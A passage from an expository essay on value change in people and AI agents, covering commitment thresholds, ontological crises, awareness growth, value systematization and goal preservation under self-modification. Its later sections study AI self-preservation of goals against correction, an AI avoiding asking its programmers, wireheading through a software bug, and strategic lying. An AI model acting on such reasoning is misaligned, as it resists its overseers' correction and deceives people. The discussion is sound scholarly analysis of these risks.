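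The first formula is a version of Hansson's rule of least change that uses commitments instead of a simple count. It also replaces the priority index. In Hansson's model, the particular change determines which options are loose, whereas a person's commitments persist from one experience to the next.

### Long stability and sudden change

In the commitment model, an experience below the threshold has no effect. Paris could see a hundred deaths of intensity 7 and prefer medicine exactly as before, but a single experience of intensity 9 would change her mind. An observer would see no change for years and then an abrupt switch, much as in reports of sudden conversion.

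It seems more likely that repeated experiences gradually weaken a commitment. Strohmaier and Messerli don't specify what determines commitment, though they mention personality, social pressure and institutions, and suggest that arguments might strengthen it. We could extend their model so that each death reduces Paris's commitment by 0.5. Her commitment would then be 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 at the four deaths, and she would switch at the fourth, although it was no more intense than the others. If asked, she might well name the fourth death as the cause.

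A slowly changing weight can also change behaviour suddenly. The player in the cooperation game, for example, starts to cooperate only when her concern for the other player passes one half. If the weight that Paris gives to the rewards of medicine has been falling, the salary that would persuade her to move to physics should also have been falling before she switched, whereas if only her commitment has been weakening, that salary should have stayed the same until then. A survey question about which subject she preferred couldn't distinguish these explanations, but one about the salary needed to change her mind might.

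Even this difference could become less clear. Preferring medicine to physics with an extra £5,000 a year and preferring it to physics with an extra £10,000 are separate preferences. If Paris is less committed to the second, a moderate experience might reverse only that one. With many such preferences and a different level of commitment to each, the model could produce a gradual change made up of small jumps.

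### Commitment and strength of preference

Commitment to a preference is different from the preference's strength, which utility functions measure. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the difference with a fickle lover, who intensely wants to be with one person and a day or two later wants someone else. His preference is strong but not robust. Most people's preference for having $1,010 in the bank over $1,000 is weak but robust. They would make little effort to get the extra ten dollars, but it might take conversion to a religion of poverty to make them prefer the smaller sum.

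So even a complete description of someone's weights and component value functions may not be enough to predict whether their values will change. Doyle and Paris could have had identical utility functions before the patient died. Any theory that predicts value drift from the utility function alone would have to predict that the same experience would change both people's values in the same way.

The model also doesn't show what kind of change Doyle has made. He may now value medicine less because he gives less weight to helping people, because he has come to think that doctors help people less than physicists do, or because he has begun to care about peace of mind. The model uses his ranking of subjects, which is the same in each case. To distinguish these changes, one would have to apply the model to his preferences between more finely described options.

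### What measuring commitment would take

Strohmaier and Messerli treat their proposal as a hypothesis that still needs evidence. The main difficulty is measuring intensity independently of its effects. If we set Paris's commitment above 7 because she didn't change, and the intensity of the death above 6 because Doyle did, we have only described what happened, since we could have chosen numbers to fit any other outcome equally well.

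They suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a rough measure of its intensity. Very good and very bad experiences would both count as intense, and neutral ones would not. People can report this at the time, before anyone knows whether they will change. But a severe toothache is very unpleasant and rarely makes anyone change their degree. A defender of the model can answer that toothache doesn't suggest a preference for physics. That answer requires a second, independent measure of what an experience suggests, and it is not obvious why a patient's death should suggest physics and not a different branch of medicine.

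The inequality also puts intensity and commitment on one scale, and comparing Doyle with Paris requires that a 7 mean the same for both people. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a less demanding version with only high, medium and low levels, in which an experience can overturn any commitment at or below its own level. This avoids claims that one experience is twice as intense as another, but it still requires comparing intensity with commitment and comparing levels across people.

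Researchers could avoid comparing different people by studying each person separately over time. Each week, they could ask medical students to rate the intensity of their experiences and say which subject they prefer. If a student's commitment is constant, there should be a level of intensity below which experiences that count against medicine never change her preference and above which they always do. If she stayed in medicine after an experience she rated 9 but left after a similar one she rated 4, that would be evidence against a fixed threshold. But her commitment may have fallen between the two experiences, so researchers would also need to measure it before her preference changed. They might ask her how bad things would have to get before she gave up medicine, but she may not know.

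## Theory: values over things the old utility function did not describe

A utility function assigns numbers only to outcomes in its domain. When a weight rises from zero, the component value function it multiplies already exists. But if an agent's model of the world cannot represent some outcome, none of its component value functions scores that outcome, and no choice of weights can supply the missing scores.

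*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* because the agent has replaced its ontology, the states and things in its model of the world. Bayesian updating can't resolve the crisis, because it can't raise a probability from zero, and the agent had not even assigned probabilities to the new states.

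An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world outside the agent. The signal is only a proxy for what they care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

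### Translating utilities into a new model

De Blanc's own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and observations.

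The programmers have specified utilities only for the old states. To carry them over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and with probability 0.3 to an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

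De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one and preserve that structure, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should nearly do so. He therefore also looks for a map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and requires that each model can simulate the other. One should be able to predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total mismatch:

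$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first and is zero when they match. The choice of maps does not depend on the old utilities.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and improved them with small changes until no change helped. Different starts led to different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten. The table shows that solution's map and the utilities that follow from it, first for de Blanc's goal and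 then for a different goal, standing on the old second square from the left.

| New square | Old square | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, goal on second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. The other goal is harder because the second square from the left in the old corridor was also the third from the right. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the old utility function doesn't determine which one the agent wanted. The method gives full utility to one and about half to the other, which is a reasonable compromise but reveals little about the agent's goal.

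In some cases two maps fit equally well and give opposite utilities. Suppose a robot guards a sealed crate that holds either a genuine painting or a perfect copy. It can store the crate or burn it, and its sensors can't tell which painting is inside. The robot wants the painting to be genuine. Swapping the two states changes no transition and no observation, so a map that swaps them has the same mismatch as one that doesn't, and the method could translate a wish for the genuine painting into a wish for the copy. This could happen even if the new model were identical to the old one. Letting the utilities or the labels influence the map would prevent it, but de Blanc's first requirement excludes labels.

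De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. He suggests that before turning the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. A later change of model would then look like an ordinary derived change, because all the utilities would be in place from the start. But where several maps fit equally well, the programmers would have to choose one, and their choice would determine part of what the agent values.

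He also asks how people reinterpret their values in such a crisis. Human values may not be translatable state by state. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt (2025) writes that a single human value isn't a single concept, plan or piece of brain matter. Someone who meets an old friend may feel a brief warmth but no pull back to the ways they used to spend time together. If valuing a friendship includes those habits, a map that finds the right counterpart for the concept "friend" would carry over only part of the value.

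### Adding possibilities

Most discoveries add new possibilities to the old ones. Decision theorists call this *awareness growth*, and Hansson models it with an operation that adds an alternative. Suppose a man ranks law above teaching and teaching above nursing, and then hears of midwifery. He could rank it in seven places: above all three, below all three, in either of the two gaps, or level with any one of the three. All seven keep his old preferences intact, so those preferences can't determine where midwifery belongs.

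Bradley's rule is that the agent's new attitudes, conditional on the old domain, should equal its old unconditional attitudes. Suppose a woman thinks tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, with desirabilities of 2 and −2. She then realises that it could be a drama, and gives that a probability of 0.2. The average desirability must remain zero, so the desirabilities of a thriller and a comedy change, but the difference between them is still 4.

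| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | −2 | |
| After, if she likes dramas | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| After, if she dislikes dramas | 4 | 0 | −8 |

Bradley's rule is compatible with both results, because it doesn't determine how much she likes dramas.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) reach a similar position from axioms about choice. They define a state of the world by the consequence that each available act would have in it. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. One of their examples is Columbus, who could weigh drowning, turning back and reaching India, but not finding a continent he had never imagined.

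Their main new axiom requires that a person's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences stay the same after a discovery. Together with the usual axioms and one that keeps preferences over the old states consistent, it implies that the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old consequence, and that old states keep their relative probabilities. The second implication is called reverse Bayesianism. If Columbus thought he was three times as likely to reach India as to turn back, he should keep that ratio after giving some probability to a new continent. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the utility of the continent, and *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that it doesn't fully determine the new probabilities either.

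Karni and Vierø assume that old utilities survive, so their theorem is not evidence that people's values survive. But their axiom can be used to test whether someone's old values have changed. Suppose an employee prefers a strict firm with high pay to a relaxed one with low pay, and then learns that she could work for herself. If she ranks self-employment first and still prefers the strict firm to the relaxed one, she has only extended her utility function. If the discovery makes her care about freedom so much that she now prefers the relaxed firm, her valuation of the old outcomes has changed too.

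### When a discovery changes old comparisons

The test is harder to apply when a discovery divides old outcomes into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this *refinement*, and use *expansion* for the addition of an outcome, such as the drama. They argue that rational people can violate reverse Bayesianism in both cases.

The example of expansion is a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party, which he had never considered. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to an innocent friendship. The example of refinement returns to the cinema. A filmgoer with poor French and German realises that the difficulty of the language will affect her enjoyment. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and probably chose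 a film with easy language. Because she associates easy language with thrillers, she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

The same example shows how refinement can change preferences. Suppose she first thought thrillers and comedies equally likely. She now thinks there is an 80% chance that the film's language is easy, and that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. About 90% of the thrillers she might see have easy language, compared with 63% of the comedies. If easy language adds one point to her enjoyment of either kind of film, her preference for thrillers over comedies grows by about 0.27 points. Under Bradley's rule, the gap would have stayed the same. But she may always have wanted to understand what she watches, in which case the change is derived.

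To find out whether her values had changed, we would have to compare her rankings of fully described films, such as a thriller in easy French, before and after. But she couldn't have given the earlier ranking, because she had never thought about difficulty. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for growing awareness, because the propositions a person already had come to cover different possibilities and relate to one another differently.

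A defender could divide the change into two steps, with awareness first growing while all the old probability ratios stay the same, and an ordinary learning event then altering them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but uses similar counterexamples by Anna Mahtani to argue that theorists must explain how awareness is revised before they can say how beliefs should extend to the new possibilities. The dispute is about probabilities, but the same difficulty arises for any rule for extending utilities.

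Some later models allow for more disruptive discoveries. Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent expect consequences it can't yet imagine and assign them a utility in advance. This could explain why a cautious person stays at home, but a general utility for the unknown doesn't determine how she will value a particular discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out states the agent had thought possible, which comes closer to an ontological crisis. In de Blanc's corridor, the discovery rules out every old state, so no old ratios remain to preserve.

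### Must an open-ended world change our values?

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that growing awareness makes changes in values unavoidable. People have limited minds and don't start life with a complete representation of the world, so they meet situations they have never considered and have no evaluative attitude towards. They have to form one in order to act, and Ammann holds that because the situation is truly new, the attitude can't have been there all along. She counts replacing, adding and refining a value as changes in values. In her example of refinement, Clara first thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later comes to think it also rules out deceiving people with true statements.

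An opponent can say that the later value was latent. Ammann replies that a person would then have needed, from the beginning, a representation of everything she would ever come to value. This requirement seems too strong, because a general value can apply to things nobody has thought of. Someone who wants there to be less pain doesn't need a prior opinion about octopuses. If she learns that they feel pain, her existing value implies that hurting them is bad, so coming to care about them is a derived change.

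The argument works better where the old values don't settle the answer. Suppose that in every case Clara had considered, people either told the truth and misled nobody, or lied and deceived someone. Two component value functions fit all her judgements. One penalises false statements and the other penalises deception, so they differ on misleading truths and on lies that fool nobody. When she first meets a misleading truth, she could adopt either function. Ammann treats this openness as a mark of a real change in values, since a change that could only have gone one way might be the unfolding of a fixed value.

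If Clara comes to dislike misleading truths for their own sake, and nothing she valued before settled whether they were acceptable, she has gained a fundamental preference, so her terminal values have changed. The change is mild because she still ranks all the old cases as before. If she had previously judged misleading truths acceptable, her new view would be a reevaluation. Ammann's argument therefore supports the claim that limited agents gain terminal preferences, but not the claim that they must give up or reverse those they already have.

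An opponent might still say that Clara has always valued something deeper, such as trust, and has only learned what serves it. Ammann objects that one can always suppose such a value. As with Stigler and Becker's hidden goods, the claim needs independent evidence.

The argument also bears on experiences such as becoming a parent, which the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative and which Ammann uses as examples of changing values. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (2022) that decisions about such experiences are best seen as ones in which a person expects her awareness to grow. If only her awareness grows, a new parent might value a kind of life she couldn't have imagined and still rank the lives she could imagine as before. If she also comes to care less about her career, she has reweighted something she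 already valued.

### Old values as cases of a simpler one

New concepts can also lead people to reinterpret values they already hold. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes an agent that learns to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to Newtonian mechanics becoming a special case of general relativity. The agent weighs simplicity against *conservatism*, the preservation of its existing values and goals, much as a scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.

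Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where they conflict or don't give one. They must also accept conclusions that most people reject, so Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. Milder examples are people who extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle, or who combine many separate worries about nature into an environmentalist outlook.

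Whether systematization changes terminal values depends on what happens to the old ones. Suppose a woman comes to see honesty and fairness as forms of respect for others. Being honest is part of what respect means to her, so she still wants it for its own sake. If she ranks all familiar outcomes the same way she did before, she has found a shorter description of her utility function and perhaps a way to extend it to new cases.

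A utilitarian, by contrast, wants honesty only as a means to welfare. Suppose a woman gives honesty a weight of 0.3 and welfare a weight of 0.7, and her dying uncle asks whether his novel was any good. The truth scores 1 on honesty and 0.4 on welfare, and a kind lie scores 0 and 0.6. The truth is worth 0.58 and the lie 0.42, so she tells him the truth. After she becomes a utilitarian, the truth is worth 0.4 and the lie 0.6, so she lies. She used to prefer the more honest of two outcomes that differed only in honesty, and now she is indifferent between them. She has abandoned honesty as a terminal value and moved all her weight to welfare, which she already cared about.

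If the unifying value is new to the agent, the change is a replacement. Ngo's example of a child who wants to win games and later wants large-scale achievements is a replacement if the adult no longer cares about games. The widening moral circle looks more like reevaluation, because outcomes for strangers now score on a value that used to cover only family and friends. As with car safety, it would be a reweighting if the welfare of strangers were a separate value on the list. Systematization can therefore be an extension, a reweighting, a reevaluation or a replacement, and Ngo's definition doesn't distinguish between them.

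Familiar choices may not reveal the difference. A utilitarian who thinks honesty usually promotes welfare will usually be honest, just as Newton's equations remain very accurate at everyday speeds. Ngo worries that good behaviour could change from a terminal goal of an AI system to a means to something else without any immediate change in what the system does. Detecting the change would require looking at unusual cases in which the old and new values conflict.

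Ngo offers evidence of this kind from moral foundations theory, which divides morality into five basic concerns. He says many Westerners treat avoiding harm as fundamental and the other four as means to it, and they are much less likely than others to condemn strange but harmless acts, such as consensually eating the dead. But this comparison between groups doesn't show that the Westerners ever held all five as terminal values, since they may have grown up with fewer.

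People's accounts of their own systematizing may also be unreliable. One critic of Ngo suspects that in many self-described utilitarians, a verbal part of the mind conflicts with other motives and sometimes suppresses them. The broad value may also be only a means to serving narrower ones. A man who loves Alice and Bob might devote himself to the national economy because they live in it. He would seem to have come to care about everyone, but if he had to choose between the economy and Bob, he would choose Bob.

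Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*, in which a value becomes narrower. An AI system that wants to acquire resources might train for a long time in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money would earn as much reward there as wanting resources, and the broader value could disappear if the narrower one is simpler to represent. Similarly, a person who wants to do good in general may gradually come to care mainly about one cause. In both cases, what was at first only one way of satisfying a value becomes a terminal value. An observer could detect the change only by offering a different resource or a better cause.

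## Theory: how an agent judges a coming change in its own utility function

An agent that can predict a change in its own terminal values may be able to prevent or promote it. What it does will depend in particular on whether it scores the future with the utility function it has now or the one it will have later.

### The argument for goal preservation

Suppose the woman with two job offers won't choose until next year. By then her weight on career will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 and her weight on family will have risen from 0.4 to 0.6, so she will take job B. By her present utility function, job A is worth 0.66 and job B is worth 0.56. The change will therefore lose her 0.10 by that function, and she should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to prevent it. Next year she will prefer B and be glad she changed, but her present utility function doesn't count that gladness because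 it scores only the jobs.

In general, let U be the agent's present utility function and V the one it might switch to. Let $\pi_U$ be the policy (the plan of action) that does best by U, and $\pi_V$ the one that does best by V. Then

$$E[U \mid \pi_U] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \pi_V]$$

because no policy can have a higher expected U than the one chosen to maximise it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will therefore try to preserve its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give the example of a machine that wants to make paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It hasn't switched yet, so it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the old goal will usually win.

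The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If the woman's career weight were going to fall only to 0.55, she would still take job A, and the change would leave her no worse off by her present utility function. She has a reason to resist a reweighting only if it would change a choice she expects to make. She also has no reason to resist learning. If she learned that firm A had frozen promotions, she might switch to job B, but that switch would be an improvement by her present utility function.

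### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In its model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. The agent gets between 0 and 1 units of utility per step and discounts each later step by a further factor of γ. It can make any modification at any time, so a proof that it won't modify itself also covers agents with less power to do so.

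"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" distinguishes three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its own behaviour as if the modification would not change it. A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how it would behave after the modification.

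One example in the paper is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a steady 1 per step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that the program averages 0.5 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of typing the command | Result |
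|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May type it by accident |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps playing chess |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and uses its current utility function to evaluate them. Such an agent might still rewrite its code to run faster, but it would keep behaving in essentially the same way.

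People sometimes reason like each of these agents. Someone who would gladly take a drug that made him content with any life is reasoning hedonistically. A student who plans to work in a bank for twenty years and then give his savings away is reasoning ignorantly if he never asks whether he will still want to.

A hedonistic choice does not always clearly change the agent's goal. Miller and colleagues discuss a machine that tampers with the internal meter that measures its success. They think we should say the machine wanted a high reading all along and we were mistaken about its goal.

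### The timing objection

Some philosophers argue that it is not instrumentally irrational for an agent to abandon a goal. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She did not fail at her goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, or on Tuesday, because eating cake was no longer her goal. If instrumental rationality requires only that people not fail at goals they have at the time, Ronya has been instrumentally rational. The philosophers are not predicting that agents will abandon their goals.

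One reply is to state the goal more exactly. Suppose Ronya wants to minimise the number of times someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. On Monday she can predict that this number will be zero if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, so her Monday goal gives her a reason to keep it. The philosophers answer that refusing the cake on Tuesday would be a failure only by a goal she no longer has.

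The two sides seem to have different kinds of desire in mind. Most people who want cake tomorrow want it only if they will still feel like it, and they lose nothing if the desire goes away. A mother's wish for her child to be safe isn't conditional in this way. If she took a pill that ended her concern and the child then came to harm, her utility function from before the pill would rate the harm just as bad as if she still cared. The objection is right about conditional desires. But a utility function that scores outcomes whether or not the agent will still care about them represents unconditional desires, and the inequality holds for these.

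An agent that wants paperclips but looks only one step ahead would be indifferent between two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, even if one of them would also make it want cakes from then on. An agent that cares about all the paperclips it will ever make would prefer the action that leaves its goal unchanged.

### When a change pays

The inequality assumes that a new utility function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour, which Everitt and colleagues make an explicit assumption of their model. This assumption fails if others can see the agent's utility function and treat the agent differently because of it. Omohundro noted that an agent might add a desire for costly revenge to its utility function, because an opponent who knew about that desire might not attack.

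Promises work the same way. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it rather than mean. Suppose her niceness adds 10 to the machine's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has been nice, the machine does better by withholding the reward. Alice knows this, so she is mean and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine adopts promise-keeping as a terminal value for instrumental reasons, by visibly adding a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 for a broken promise. After Alice has been nice, the machine would get 7 from keeping its promise and 5 from breaking it. Alice can now trust the machine, which gets 7 instead of 0 by its old utility function.

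An agent could also gain an advantage in bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But two agents like this would get nothing.

An agent can also benefit from remaining able to lie. Suppose a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave the castle alone if they know it is strong and destroy it if they know it is weak, in which case the machine loses 10. If they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields, and the machine loses 2. A machine that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the machine loses 5 on average. If everyone knows the machine can lie, attackers can't rely on what it says, so it loses 2 each time.

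These benefits depend on other agents believing that the change is real. The agent would do even better if it could convince them without changing, so the others have good reason to demand proof. Miller and colleagues point out that a reputation for honesty can provide some of the same benefits in repeated dealings, without any change to the utility function.

### Small changes that add up

The blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi accepts because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. He then gets the same offer again.

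Each pill is a small reweighting. If Gandhi's weight on not killing starts at 1, it is $0.99^n$ after n pills, and 69 pills reduce it to just under one half. To work through the example, suppose each payment is worth 1 to him, and the harm he can expect to do at weight w is 90(1/w − 1). This is zero at full weight and 90 when the weight has halved. A Gandhi whose weight is w then counts the extra harm from one more pill as

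$$w \times 90\left(\frac{1}{0.99\,w} - \frac{1}{w}\right) \approx 0.91$$

The w cancels out because, in this example, each pill adds more harm than the last but Gandhi's concern for harm falls by exactly enough to offset it. Every later Gandhi therefore sees the next pill as a gain of 0.09, just as the first one did, and takes it. The first Gandhi, who counts all harm at full weight, would judge the results very differently.

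| Pills | Weight on not killing | Expected harm | Total value to the first Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 20.04 | −0.04 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 90.1 | −21.1 |
| 138 | 0.25 | 270.2 | −132.2 |

The first Gandhi wants to take ten pills and stop. He slightly prefers no pills to twenty, and he would certainly refuse 69. If he expects his later selves to look only one pill ahead and keep accepting, he should refuse the first pill, even though it would be a good deal on its own.

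Gandhi can do better with a precommitment. He could leave half a million dollars from his first payment with a friend and agree to forfeit it if he ever takes an eleventh pill. After ten pills, the most he could expect to gain from taking more is just under 0.5 by his weights at that point, so he stops. The deposit works because the pills don't change how much he values money. A solemn vow would be less reliable if the pills also made him care less about vows.

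Miller and colleagues describe a similar sequence that ends with a negative weight. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to make it binding, both give half their weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave them with 40 of each product, while surrender would lead to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared utility function values war at 40 and surrender at 100, so they surrender. The paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes, and it now wants to get rid of paperclips, which were all it originally cared about.

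To prevent this, the machine could include a rule in its first change that it will accept a later change only if that change is also an improvement by its original utility function. The same rule would stop Gandhi after ten pills, because the eleventh lowers the total for the first Gandhi. But the rule gives the thumbtack maximiser less reason to trust the machine. The maximiser wanted an ally that really cared about thumbtacks, and the machine would still judge changes to itself by its original goal.

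### Careless choosers

An agent's values can also deteriorate through its own small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality. One kind, the ε-optimiser, may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε. Because the agent discounts the future, it counts a loss at step t as only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its full size. A modification that costs $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step t therefore looks no worse than ε today. The most the agent can lose by step t, compared with an agent that hasn't modified itself, is

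$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is all the value there is to lose. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 at step 50, and the full 10 from step 67 onwards.

Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information don't deteriorate like this. With the same discount factor, a perfect chooser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. It has the wrong values, but it keeps them from getting worse. Tětek and colleagues find the same for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor.

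These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. The model also assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. People can't rewrite themselves at will, but they choose imperfectly and discount the future. The result therefore suggests one way a person's values could drift far without any single decision looking like a serious mistake.

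### An agent that is indifferent to the change

Goal preservation is a problem for designers who want to correct a machine's values after they have switched it on. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a machine that gives equal probability to two theories, that it should bake cakes and that it should cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which theory is right. Suppose it already knows that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which will then be worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask.

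The machine violates the limit on foreseeable change that applies to any agent learning what it values. If it is sure the answer will be cake, it should already value only cake. Armstrong shows that the limit has to hold conditional on any fact, not just on average. Otherwise the machine could still want to avoid an answer such as "the right option is whichever is harder". He admits that it isn't clear how to build a machine that satisfies this condition.

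His alternative is a machine that doesn't treat the change as learning. It maximises a utility function u until it receives a signal to switch to another one, v. Its utility function then becomes

$$v - E(v \mid \text{switch}) + E(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The designers give the signal a tiny chance of failing, so that the last term has a definite meaning. Suppose the machine would expect 10 units of u if the signal failed, and expects 4 units of v after a successful switch. Its new utility function is v − 4 + 10, which has an expected value of 10. It expects 10 in either case, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal or by bringing it about. After the switch it behaves like any other agent that maximises v, because the constants don't affect its choices.

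This machine resembles what Everitt and colleagues call the hedonistic agent, because it scores the future by the utility function it will have then. Unlike that agent, it gains nothing by changing its utility function, because the constants cancel any gain. An agent can therefore have a utility function at every moment, and foresee that the function will change, without trying to prevent the change.

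This indifference has some odd effects. Suppose the machine can get 5 units of u today or 8 next month, and it knows it will switch to v next week. It will wait for the 8 units, even though it will no longer want them by then. Armstrong proves that before the switch the machine always acts as if it will never happen. It would also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. And since it has no wish to be corrected, it may not protect the mechanism that lets people correct it.

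### Choosing for a later self

People have no such constants, and they often face changes they can't prevent without giving up something important. Laurie Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, are transformative because a person can't know beforehand what they will be like and because they may change her core preferences. A woman deciding whether to have a child therefore doesn't know what utility to give to becoming a parent, so she can't calculate its expected utility. Paul suggests that she ask instead how much she wants to discover what that life is like.

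Critics reply that she can learn from other people. If 40 per cent of the parents who resemble her put the value of parenthood at 2 and the rest put it at 4, she can use an estimate of 3.2 without knowing how it will feel. But even if she could predict her later utility function perfectly, she would still have to decide how much it should count now. (How far new parents' values really change is a matter for surveys.)

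The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced this problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on Open for Debate, he proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group, so it should use a weighted average of their utilities, much like Harsanyi's weighted sum but with selves in place of people. The present self may count for more, but it must give some weight to future selves, who will live with the results. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

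Take a woman who now puts the value of being a parent at 4 and of remaining childless at 6. If she has a child, she will come to put the value of being a parent at 9. If she doesn't, her utilities will stay the same. Let p be the weight of her present self and 1 − p the weight of her later self. Having a child is then worth

$$4p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 5p$$

and remaining childless is worth 6. She should have the child if p is below 0.6. With equal weights, for example, having a child is worth 6.5. If only her present utilities counted, she would remain childless.

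The result also depends on how the two selves' utility scales compare. Someone who is unsure which utility function is hers faces the same problem. If the later self's utilities as a parent were half as large, having a child would never be worth more than 4.5, whatever the weights.

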